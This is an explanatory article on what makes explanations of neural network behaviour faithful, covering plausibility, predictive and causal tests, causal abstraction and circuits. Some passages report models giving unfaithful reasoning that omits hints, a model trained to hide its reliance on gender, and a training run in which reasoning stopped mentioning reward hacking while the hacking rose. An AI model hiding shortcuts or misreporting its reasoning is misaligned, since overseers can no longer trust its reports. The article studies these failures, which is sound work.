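# Faithfulness Criteria for Explanations of Neural Network Behaviour

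## Explanations of neural networks and the demand that they be faithful

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Training automatically adjusts the numbers the network multiplies by, called weights, over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. No programmer chooses how the network solves its task, so anyone who wants to know has to find out afterwards. An explanation of a network's behaviour is faithful when it accurately describes how the network produced that behaviour. Researchers broadly accept this definition but disagree about what it takes to meet it.

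Anyone with a neural network's code can follow every operation it performs, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, but this does not tell them whether the network treats groups fairly or copes with an unusual kind of input. For that they need a higher-level description, which can be wrong about the network in ways that a list of its operations cannot.

### Networks, their states and the behaviour to explain

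A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and outputs a new list. The list at a given layer and position for a given input is called an internal state, or activation. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and each number in a hidden layer's list is the value of a hidden unit.

A network's internal states mean little to a human reader until they are decoded, or translated into something readable, such as a number, a word or a symbolic structure. A common decoding tool is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal states. If a probe can predict from a hidden layer whether the subject of a sentence is plural, then the layer carries that information, but the network may not use it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*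 (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, stresses this difference between what a model encodes and what it uses. It cites experiments in which language models encoded tense and number although neither was relevant to the task. To study what a network uses, researchers intervene by changing an internal state during a run and observing how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, or patching, they replace the state with the one that the network has on a different input.

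An explanation of a neural network's behaviour applies to a stated range of inputs, and that range is part of the claim. It may be a single case, such as why one applicant got a particular score, or all the inputs the model is likely to receive. Lyu and colleagues call the first kind of explanation local and the second global. A network that adds three digits, for example, has 1,000 possible inputs, and a table of 1,000 stored answers agrees with it on every one. If 12 replaces one of the digits, the table has no entry, while the network may well return the right sum. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, uses a similar case to argue that agreement on the original range is not enough, because the point of looking inside a network is to learn which algorithm it runs and so predict what it will do on other inputs.

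Explanations take several forms. Some list important inputs, such as the words of a film review ranked by their contribution to the verdict "positive". Others identify a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces the behaviour. Still others describe an algorithm, or decode a series of internal states into a symbolic derivation, in which each expression follows from earlier ones by a stated rule.

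A language model can also give an explanation in its own words, often as a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Such explanations are easy to obtain but can be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts what Lindsey and colleagues found when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and another part performed addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

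### Plausible and faithful explanations

The schoolbook answer is a plausible explanation, meaning that people find it convincing whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction central to the field. They define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complained that many researchers measured plausibility and reported it as faithfulness, or did not say which they had measured. Their example of the harm is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual grounds. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

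Faithfulness and plausibility can each exist without the other. Lyu and colleagues note that a copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that no audience could use. Conversely, if researchers asked people which features they would use themselves, then presented their answers back to them as an explanation of the model, they would find it very convincing. The survey also describes a deliberately deceptive case, in which Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put very little attention weight on "he" and "she" while still relying on gender to make its predictions. Attention weight is often taken as a sign of a word's importance, so a user who looked at the weights would have seen no bias.

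Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing whether it is faithful, because people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also ruled out testing faithfulness by whether explanations help people do a task better. For example, a system might highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

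A clinician may use an explanation to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that an unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to rely on the wrong grounds. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models got between 86 and 92 per cent right and gave their reasoning in steps. The researchers then blanked out the part of the question behind one stated step at a time and asked again. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer. Taken alone, this is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, since a case history often holds several clues to the same diagnosis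 and losing one may not matter. Their test with hints gave stronger evidence. When they added a line naming a wrong option as the correct one, the models chose that option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

A correct answer does not show that its explanation is faithful either. On 150 questions of the same type, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations of correct answers often scored lower on causal faithfulness than explanations of incorrect ones.

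An unfaithful explanation wastes the time of an engineer debugging a system and leaves the fault in place. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign, and the written reasoning is that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe this will look for a fault in detection rather than classification, and cyclists will remain in danger.

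### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed that researchers stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property of an explanation method. Researchers had mostly used the binary question to reject methods, by finding one case where the explanation did not match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that such a case could always be found. They argued that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must deviate from the model's real reasoning for some input. A test that every method fails does not help someone choose between methods. They instead called for measures that could show a method to be faithful enough for a given use, either for particular models and tasks (perhaps film reviews but not question answering) or for particular regions of the input space. They left the development of these measures to the field.

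An explanation can leave things out without being wrong, which the argument overlooks. Barez and colleagues rely on this distinction when they allow that a chain of thought can omit many internal computations and still be faithful, as long as it identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. A short explanation of a simple network can be exactly right. For large networks, though, the practical case for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree seems sound, because counterexamples have been easy to find.

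Even a graded measure of faithfulness depends on what the explanation is taken to claim. Suppose an explanation consists of five words from a review. One reader may take it to mean that the model's verdict depends on those words, and test this by deleting them to see whether the model's confidence falls. Another may take it to mean that those words are enough for the verdict, and delete everything else to see whether the confidence holds. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank a pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. In their view, faithfulness requires every explanation's claims about the model to be accurate but does not specify what those claims are. Their proof covers only explanations that select or weight parts of the input, but it is even less clear what an explanation claims when it is an algorithm.

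### The three-number adder

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses as its running example a network that takes three numbers, a, b and c, and returns a + b + c, which is small enough to check entirely by hand. One explanation is that the network adds a and b first, then c. A rival explanation is that it adds b and c first, then a. Both explanations give the right output for every input.

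In an appendix, Geiger and colleagues write out the weights of one such network. It has a single hidden layer of three units:

- h₁ = a + b
- h₂ = a + b + c
- h₃ = c
- output = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂ + 0 × h₃

The network gets its answer from the second unit, which takes in a, b and c separately and sums them in one step. A probe on the first unit recovers a + b without error, but this isn't good evidence for the first account because that unit's output weight is zero.

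Three questions about an explanation are easy to confuse but have different answers here: whether it predicts the network's outputs, whether the parts it names cause those outputs, and whether its steps match the network's internal states.

Both accounts make correct predictions, so anyone who thinks faithfulness depends only on prediction has no reason to prefer either. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the earlier literature relied on a similar assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, giving the counterexample of sorting algorithms, many of which work quite differently but return the same list.

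Answering the question about causes requires an intervention. On input (1, 2, 3), the network's hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), the first unit holds 9. If the network computed its output by adding a and b in the first unit and then adding c, patching that 9 into the first unit during the run on (1, 2, 3) would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6. The same patch would produce 12 in a second network with output weights of 1, 0 and 1, which adds its first and third units. Both networks return the same sums on every input and have a readable a + b in the first unit, so only the intervention distinguishes them. The intervention doesn't support the rival account either, since no hidden unit holds a b + c to patch. Formal causal tests generalise this procedure to whole algorithms.

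The two accounts differ in how they match the network's internal states. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) put the hidden layer in exactly the same state, yet b + c is 5 for one and 4 for the other, so no decoder, however powerful, could read b + c from that layer. The layer contains a + b, the first account's intermediate value, on every input, but the account's next step, adding c to that value, never feeds the output. Whether the first account is a match therefore depends on how much of it must correspond to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "explanatory faithfulness" to mean agreement between the steps of an explanation and the model's intermediate states, and distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement on outputs.

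Trained networks are less tidy than this one. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. At each layer they tested whether the network had added the first two numbers, the last two, the first and third, all three, or none, by patching part of the internal state and comparing the output with each account's prediction. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the total remained. In between, the account that adds the first two numbers first was more accurate than those that start with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. That account was still only partly accurate, and Pîslar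 and colleagues concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs at these layers. The account that adds all three numbers at once scored perfectly at every layer, but they call it trivial because it contains no partial sum that could be wrong.

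## The view that a faithful explanation predicts the model's behaviour

On the predictive view, both accounts of the three-number adder are faithful, because behavioural faithfulness is all that this view requires.

People mostly want an explanation of a model so that they can predict what it will do. A bank that learns which facts its model relies on, for example, wants to know how the model will treat the next applicant. If the bank can use the explanation to predict this correctly, it is hard to say what else the bank needs from it. An explanation that doesn't help the bank predict this is of little use to it, even if it describes the model's inner workings accurately.

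Outsiders can also test predictions without seeing a model's internal states. Many companies sell access to a model without releasing its weights, so an auditor can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The result does not depend on how plausible anyone finds the explanation.

### Three measures and how they disagree

Suppose a model gives an input x a score s(x), such as the probability that a film review is positive. An explanation may give each input feature a number for its importance, called an attribution (φ), or select a set of important features, called a rationale (R). Shanklin and colleagues compare three common measures of how faithful such explanations are.

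Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, applies to attributions. The tester changes the input by subtracting a perturbation I from it. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, the sum of each feature's importance times the amount by which that feature changed. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over many perturbations:

- INFD(φ) = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

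The other two measures, from DeYoung and colleagues, apply to rationales:

- sufficiency: SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)
- comprehensiveness: COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

A low sufficiency score is good because it means the selected features support the model's prediction almost as well as the whole input does. Comprehensiveness should be high, which means the prediction loses support when those features are removed.

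Suppose an input has three features, a, b and c. The model's score is 0.9 for all three together, for a alone, and for b and c together; 0.5 for a and b together; and 0.3 for c alone. One explanation selects a and another selects c.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| {c} | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

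The set {a} scores better on sufficiency and {c} scores better on comprehensiveness, and both measures are accurate about how the model responds. Feature a is enough for the verdict, but the model reaches the same verdict without it because b and c together are also enough. Removing feature c lowers the score, although c is not enough on its own.

The disagreement does not depend on the score falling from 0.9 to 0.5 when b joins a, which may seem odd behaviour for a model. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and compare three attributions. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points out of 20. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) predicts all four drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero when the test removes single features. Yet its top two features make the worst rationale of the three on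 both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because the features work in combination and removing them one at a time does not reveal this.

The requirement that an explanation predict the model's behaviour is therefore definite only if it lists the changes to the input for which the prediction should hold.

### Choices that the concept leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues fit these three measures and five others into a single formula, the faithfulness functional:

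- Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with each ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and each ω is a comparison between the original input and a changed version of it. The distribution ν determines which comparisons the tester makes. The rule ℓ gives each comparison a mark based on how the model's score changed, and A combines the marks into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness uses only one comparison, with the input minus the rationale, and the mark is the fall in the score. For infidelity, the comparisons are the perturbations, and the mark is the squared error, negated so that higher is better. The area over the perturbation curve differs from comprehensiveness only in its comparisons, which remove features step by step in order of importance.

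Shanklin and colleagues use the formula to argue that the measures disagree mainly because researchers chose to measure different things, rather than because they have rival ideas of faithfulness or measure the same quantity with different errors. Their evidence is that all eight measures use the model's scores to evaluate an explanation, and that the formula reproduces each measure's ranking exactly. Researchers have to decide what an explanation claims, which alternatives the claim covers and how strictly it must hold. The intended use of the explanation can justify these decisions.

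The appeal to a shared standard is questionable because the formula only covers measures that compare the model's scores on different inputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention the rival idea that the model's internal computation must run through the explanation, but their comparison cannot include measures of that kind. Their argument explains why predictive measures disagree with one another but does not establish that prediction is the right standard.

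Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit. The notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and official guidance says these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a method for picking the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. It compares the applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve, and divides the difference between their scores among the factors. To do this, it switches the factors one by one from the reference applicant's values to the real applicant's, records how far each switch moves the score, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The factors with the largest shares go into the notice.

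The purpose of the notice helps determine who the reference applicant should be. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused rather than approved, and where the application fell short. A comparison with an applicant close to the approval threshold shows this better than a comparison with an outstanding one. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, although Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a strong profile, at the 75th percentile on every predictor.

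Factors that act together are harder to handle. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, though neither has any effect alone, while missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

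Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing only one makes no difference, so the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. Their case partly supports the predictive view, since the applicant needs a prediction of what would happen if some figure changed. But no ranking of single factors gives the right prediction for every such change.

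### Predicting a model from its own explanations

Measures that delete features create inputs that the model would seldom meet in use, such as a review cut down to five words, and its responses to these may not reflect its normal behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided this problem by testing on real records. They studied the explanations that language models write for their own answers, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

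They wanted a test that would still work as models improve. Many earlier tests relied on misleading hints, which reveal nothing once they no longer mislead models. Such hints still work in some cases, as the medical test by Afolabi and colleagues showed.

In the new test, a model might read a description of a patient, answer whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. The researchers then take a second patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features. A separate model predicts the first model's answer for this second patient twice, once knowing only the first model's original answer and once knowing the explanation as well. If the two patients differ only in age and the first model changes its answer, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age.

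An explanation of one answer lets an observer predict another only if the two cases are close. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which no explanation of the first answer could supply.

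The researchers used seven datasets on subjects including disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, with 1,000 pairs of questions from each. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and averaged the results over five predictors. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

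- NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictors' accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, they have gained 6 of a possible 20 points, so the NSG is 30 per cent.

Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. Usefulness also depended heavily on the subject, with an average NSG of 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors arose because models do not always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, this would have limited even a perfect predictor to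 an NSG of 77.8 per cent, but the measured NSG was only 35.6 per cent.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, giving as its reason a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. This pattern was not typical of the whole test. In the income task, explanations misled most often when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in race, sex or age had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures occurred because the models had difficulty describing how they used relevant facts,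 rather than because they were hiding a social bias.

An explanation might help a predictor simply because it is sensible, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

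The same figures also pose a problem for the predictive view. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes, so the substitutes gave roughly nine-tenths of the predictive benefit even though they were written without access to how the first model reached its answer. In the other families the gap was smaller. Most of the benefit must therefore come from something other than a report of the model's own process, perhaps from reasons that any competent model would treat as relevant to the case. The result supports using self-explanations to help predict behaviour, but gives much less support to treating a high score as proof that an explanation accurately reports the model's process.

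The test also measures average performance where models had no obvious reason to misreport, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how this relates to settings where models have one. An accident at Google shows how training can create such a reason. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, the reasoning used 61 per cent fewer terms connected with reward hacking (earning reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly), while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the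 reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less when it was probably cheating more. A defender of the predictive view can fairly reply that testing predictions exposes the problem, because the reasoning had come to predict the solutions less well. But the test only works if the testers can recognise a shortcut from the solution alone. They also have to repeat the test as training continues, since a good result at the start of this run would not have held at the end.

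### Logical formulas that match a network's outputs

A predictive explanation can also be a formula that stands in for the network. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, build such surrogates out of logical combinations of input features. They take one input, such as a sentence, divide it into n parts, and mask some of the parts by replacing them with a neutral value. With n parts there are 2ⁿ masked versions, counting the original. The surrogate h predicts the network's output on each version x′ by adding up weights:

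- h(x′) = the sum of the AND weights whose parts are all visible in x′ + the sum of the OR weights with at least one part visible in x′

For example, in a review containing "not bad", an AND weight on "not" and "bad" would count towards a positive prediction only if both words were visible. The researchers choose the weights to minimise their total size while keeping the surrogate within a small error of the network on every masked version.

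They applied this method to image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, using nine or ten parts per input. Ten parts give 1,024 masked versions and about 2,000 possible weights. On average, only 10 to 79 weights per input had a noticeable effect, depending on the network. A surrogate limited to the 100 largest weights still matched the networks' outputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

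A close match alone would prove little, because a surrogate with one AND weight for every subset of the parts has as many adjustable numbers as there are masked versions. It could reproduce any set of outputs, even random ones. The match is informative because so few weights are enough. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to two conditions that most of their networks met. On average, the output rises as more of the input becomes visible, and it rises smoothly. The important combinations also recur across inputs to some extent. In a network that detects eyeglasses, a list of the 100 most common combinations covered 83 per cent of the important ones found in individual faces.

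Even so, the outputs do not determine the formula. An OR of two words with weight 1 gives the same result on every masked version as three AND weights: 1 for the first word, 1 for the second and −1 for the pair. The fitting method picks the OR because it is designed to keep the total size of the weights small. Zhang and colleagues accept that other representations are possible and that their surrogate is "not fully equivalent to the true function" of the network. They also regard the combinations as a property of the whole network, not of any particular part. The surrogate compactly predicts how one output changes when parts of one input are masked, but it is hard to read as a record of the steps the network took.

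### Different subcircuits with the same outputs

The main objection to the predictive view is that explanations based on different parts of a network can still agree on every tested output. Some researchers call this agreement observational faithfulness. It is behavioural faithfulness applied to a subcircuit, which is a subset of the network's units and connections run without the rest.

Experiments in 2026 tested how far this could narrow the choice in a network with two hidden layers of two units each. The network had learned exclusive-or, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and was small enough for the researchers to try every possible subcircuit. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four input combinations, and many of these were not parts of one another. Preferring the smallest did not leave only one, because some had the same number of connections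 but different wiring.

The researchers then tested a wider range of inputs. When they added random noise, all the subcircuits sometimes disagreed with the full network, but it was still hard to tell which of the two best was better. One seemed to follow the network's raw output more closely near the input (0, 0), while the other matched its final answer of 0 or 1 more often. Testing inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), did not settle the question either. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the tests did rank the subcircuits, but the rankings conflicted because one subcircuit did better on noisy inputs and another did better on distant ones.

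These are toy networks, and the result does not show that every large network has the same problem to the same degree. A network may also compute its answer by more than one route, so that two subcircuits are each partly right. But even in this easy case, with a known task and a complete list of candidates, comparing outputs did not identify a single candidate.

The best reply for the predictive view is that wider tests can distinguish between explanations that narrow tests cannot, and that the choice between explanations that no test can distinguish may not matter. In the network trained with almost no noise, wider tests showed that subcircuits agreeing on the four basic inputs behaved very differently elsewhere. Any input on which two explanations differ can decide between them, and if they agree on every input the model could ever receive, a person who only uses the model loses nothing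 by believing the wrong one. An explanation should therefore come with a record of tests within its stated range, ideally on inputs that were not used to find it. This may be enough for a bank or a hospital that knows what sort of cases it will see.

Predicting the model's behaviour within the tested range is not enough for someone who has to rely on the model outside that range, where explanations with equally good records may predict different behaviour. It is also not enough for an engineer who wants to repair the network and needs to know what changing one of its hidden units would do. As with the adder, only an intervention on the network's internal states can test that.

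## The view that a faithful explanation names the causes inside the model

On the causal view, an explanation is faithful only if the parts of the network it names affect the output in the way it describes. Researchers can test this by changing those parts, such as a hidden unit, and observing the output.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, derive this view from a broader theory of explanation. On that theory, explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it, so that we can say what would otherwise have happened and, at least in principle, control it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding its needle still would not prevent the storm. A quantity that a probe reads from an internal state may likewise be correlated with the model's behaviour without causing it, as a + b was in the first unit of the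 three-number adder.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that a cause also has to be described at the right level of detail. It uses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. Similarly, "unit 412 had the value 0.7" may be true and still give the wrong idea of what would have changed the output.

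### Exchanging internal states

The basic tool is the interchange intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the source input, the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and save the internal state at a chosen layer and position.
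2. Start a second run on the base input, the sentence about the Colosseum.
3. When this run reaches the chosen layer and position, replace its state with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute the output.

If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the state carried something that later layers use to name the city. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere, or parts of the model that are usually inactive may take over. The replacement comes from a real run because invented numbers could put the model in a condition that no input produces, where its behaviour would be weak evidence of how it normally works.

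An exchange like this shows where a cause is, but not which algorithm it belongs to. To test an algorithm, researchers make the matching exchange in it and check whether it predicts what the network does.

### Causal abstraction in a small network

Causal abstraction makes this comparison precise. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. The alignment map τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that ω covers,

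- τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the matching intervention on the algorithm and running it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match within both pairs or differ within both. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, "first pair same" and "second pair same", and answers yes if they have the same value.

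Their network takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and has two hidden layers of four units. Here p stands for the first layer's units and q for the second's:

- p₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and p₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- p₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and p₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)
- q₁ = max(0, p₁ + p₂ − p₃ − p₄) and q₂ = max(0, p₃ + p₄ − p₁ − p₂)
- q₃ = p₁ + p₂ and q₄ = p₃ + p₄
- output = max(0, q₁ + q₂ − 0.99q₃ − 0.99q₄)

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no.

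| Input | p₁ to p₄ | q₁ to q₄ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

The minus signs before 0.99 are essential. When both pairs differ, the sum is −1.98, which the last step turns into 0. With plus signs, the result would be 1.98, and the network would wrongly output no. *Causal Abstraction* describes a larger hand-built network for the same task that also subtracts these two terms.

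Under the alignment map, "first pair same" is true when p₁ = p₂, and "second pair same" is true when p₃ = p₄. The map omits the second hidden layer because that layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. The map is also undefined for values that never occur, such as p₁ = 5 and p₂ = 3.

The network answers no to both the base input (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source input (1, 0, 1, 1). Copying p₁ and p₂ from the source run into the base run changes the first layer to 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second to 0, 0, 1, 1, and the answer becomes yes. The algorithm predicts this answer because the exchange sets "first pair same" to false, "second pair same" is already false, and two false values match. Copying the source's answer could not have produced this result, since that answer was also no.

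An algorithm that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth, and then compares the two results, gives the same answer on all 16 inputs. On the predictive view, it would be as faithful as the first algorithm. But the first hidden layer is in the same state for (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), although the first and third objects match only in (0, 0, 0, 0). So no part of that layer represents whether the first and third objects match, and no exchange there could switch that variable on or off.

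Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The hand-built network scores 100 per cent. If the source is always the same as the base, the exchange changes nothing and the measure becomes ordinary agreement on outputs. The causal view therefore includes the predictive test and adds to it. The score also depends on which exchanges researchers try. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even a perfect score shows the algorithm to be faithful only under the interventions that were performed.

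### Rotated states and distributed alignment search

In the hand-built network, each variable has its own two units, but training usually spreads each quantity over many units and makes each unit contribute to several quantities. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that when a trained network learned the task about pairs, researchers could not match groups of its units to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm did fit after they rotated the network's internal states.

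*Causal Abstraction* gives a small example of what a rotation does. A model takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden units store the inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

- y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The input (0, 1) gives the state (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 0) gives (0.94, −0.34). Suppose a researcher thinks y₁ stores the first input, and copies y₁ from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1). If y₁ did store the first input, the model would have a 1 for both inputs and return 1. Instead the state becomes (0.94, 0.94), which corresponds to inputs of about 0.56 and 1.20, and the model returns 0. If the researcher first rotates both states back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate across, and then reverses the rotation, the state becomes (1.28, 0.60), the same as for the input (1, 1), and the model returns 1.

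In a large network nobody knows the angle in advance, and there are hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by training. For a variable that needs only one dimension, it looks for a direction v, a list of numbers of length 1, and patches only the part of the state that lies along it:

- patched state = base state + [v · (source state − base state)] v

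The search starts with a random direction v and many pairs of inputs. For each pair, the algorithm determines what the output should be after the exchange. The search patches the network along v, measures how far the output is from this target, and adjusts v slightly to reduce the error. The network's weights stay unchanged. Researchers then measure interchange-intervention accuracy on pairs the search did not use.

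Rotations are a fairly restricted kind of map. Some restriction is necessary, because a proof shows that causal abstraction becomes trivial when any map is allowed. But even a search limited to rotations chooses v because patching along it works, so that success is weaker evidence than it would be if v had been chosen in advance.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Researchers studying causes inside language models often look for circuits rather than whole algorithms. Most of these models are transformers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and an MLP processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running total at each position that later layers take as input.

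The best-known circuit comes from a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, which examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The correct next word is Mary, the indirect object. According to the study, the model finds the two names, detects which one occurs twice and predicts the other. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 mark the position of the repeated name. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the end of the sentence.

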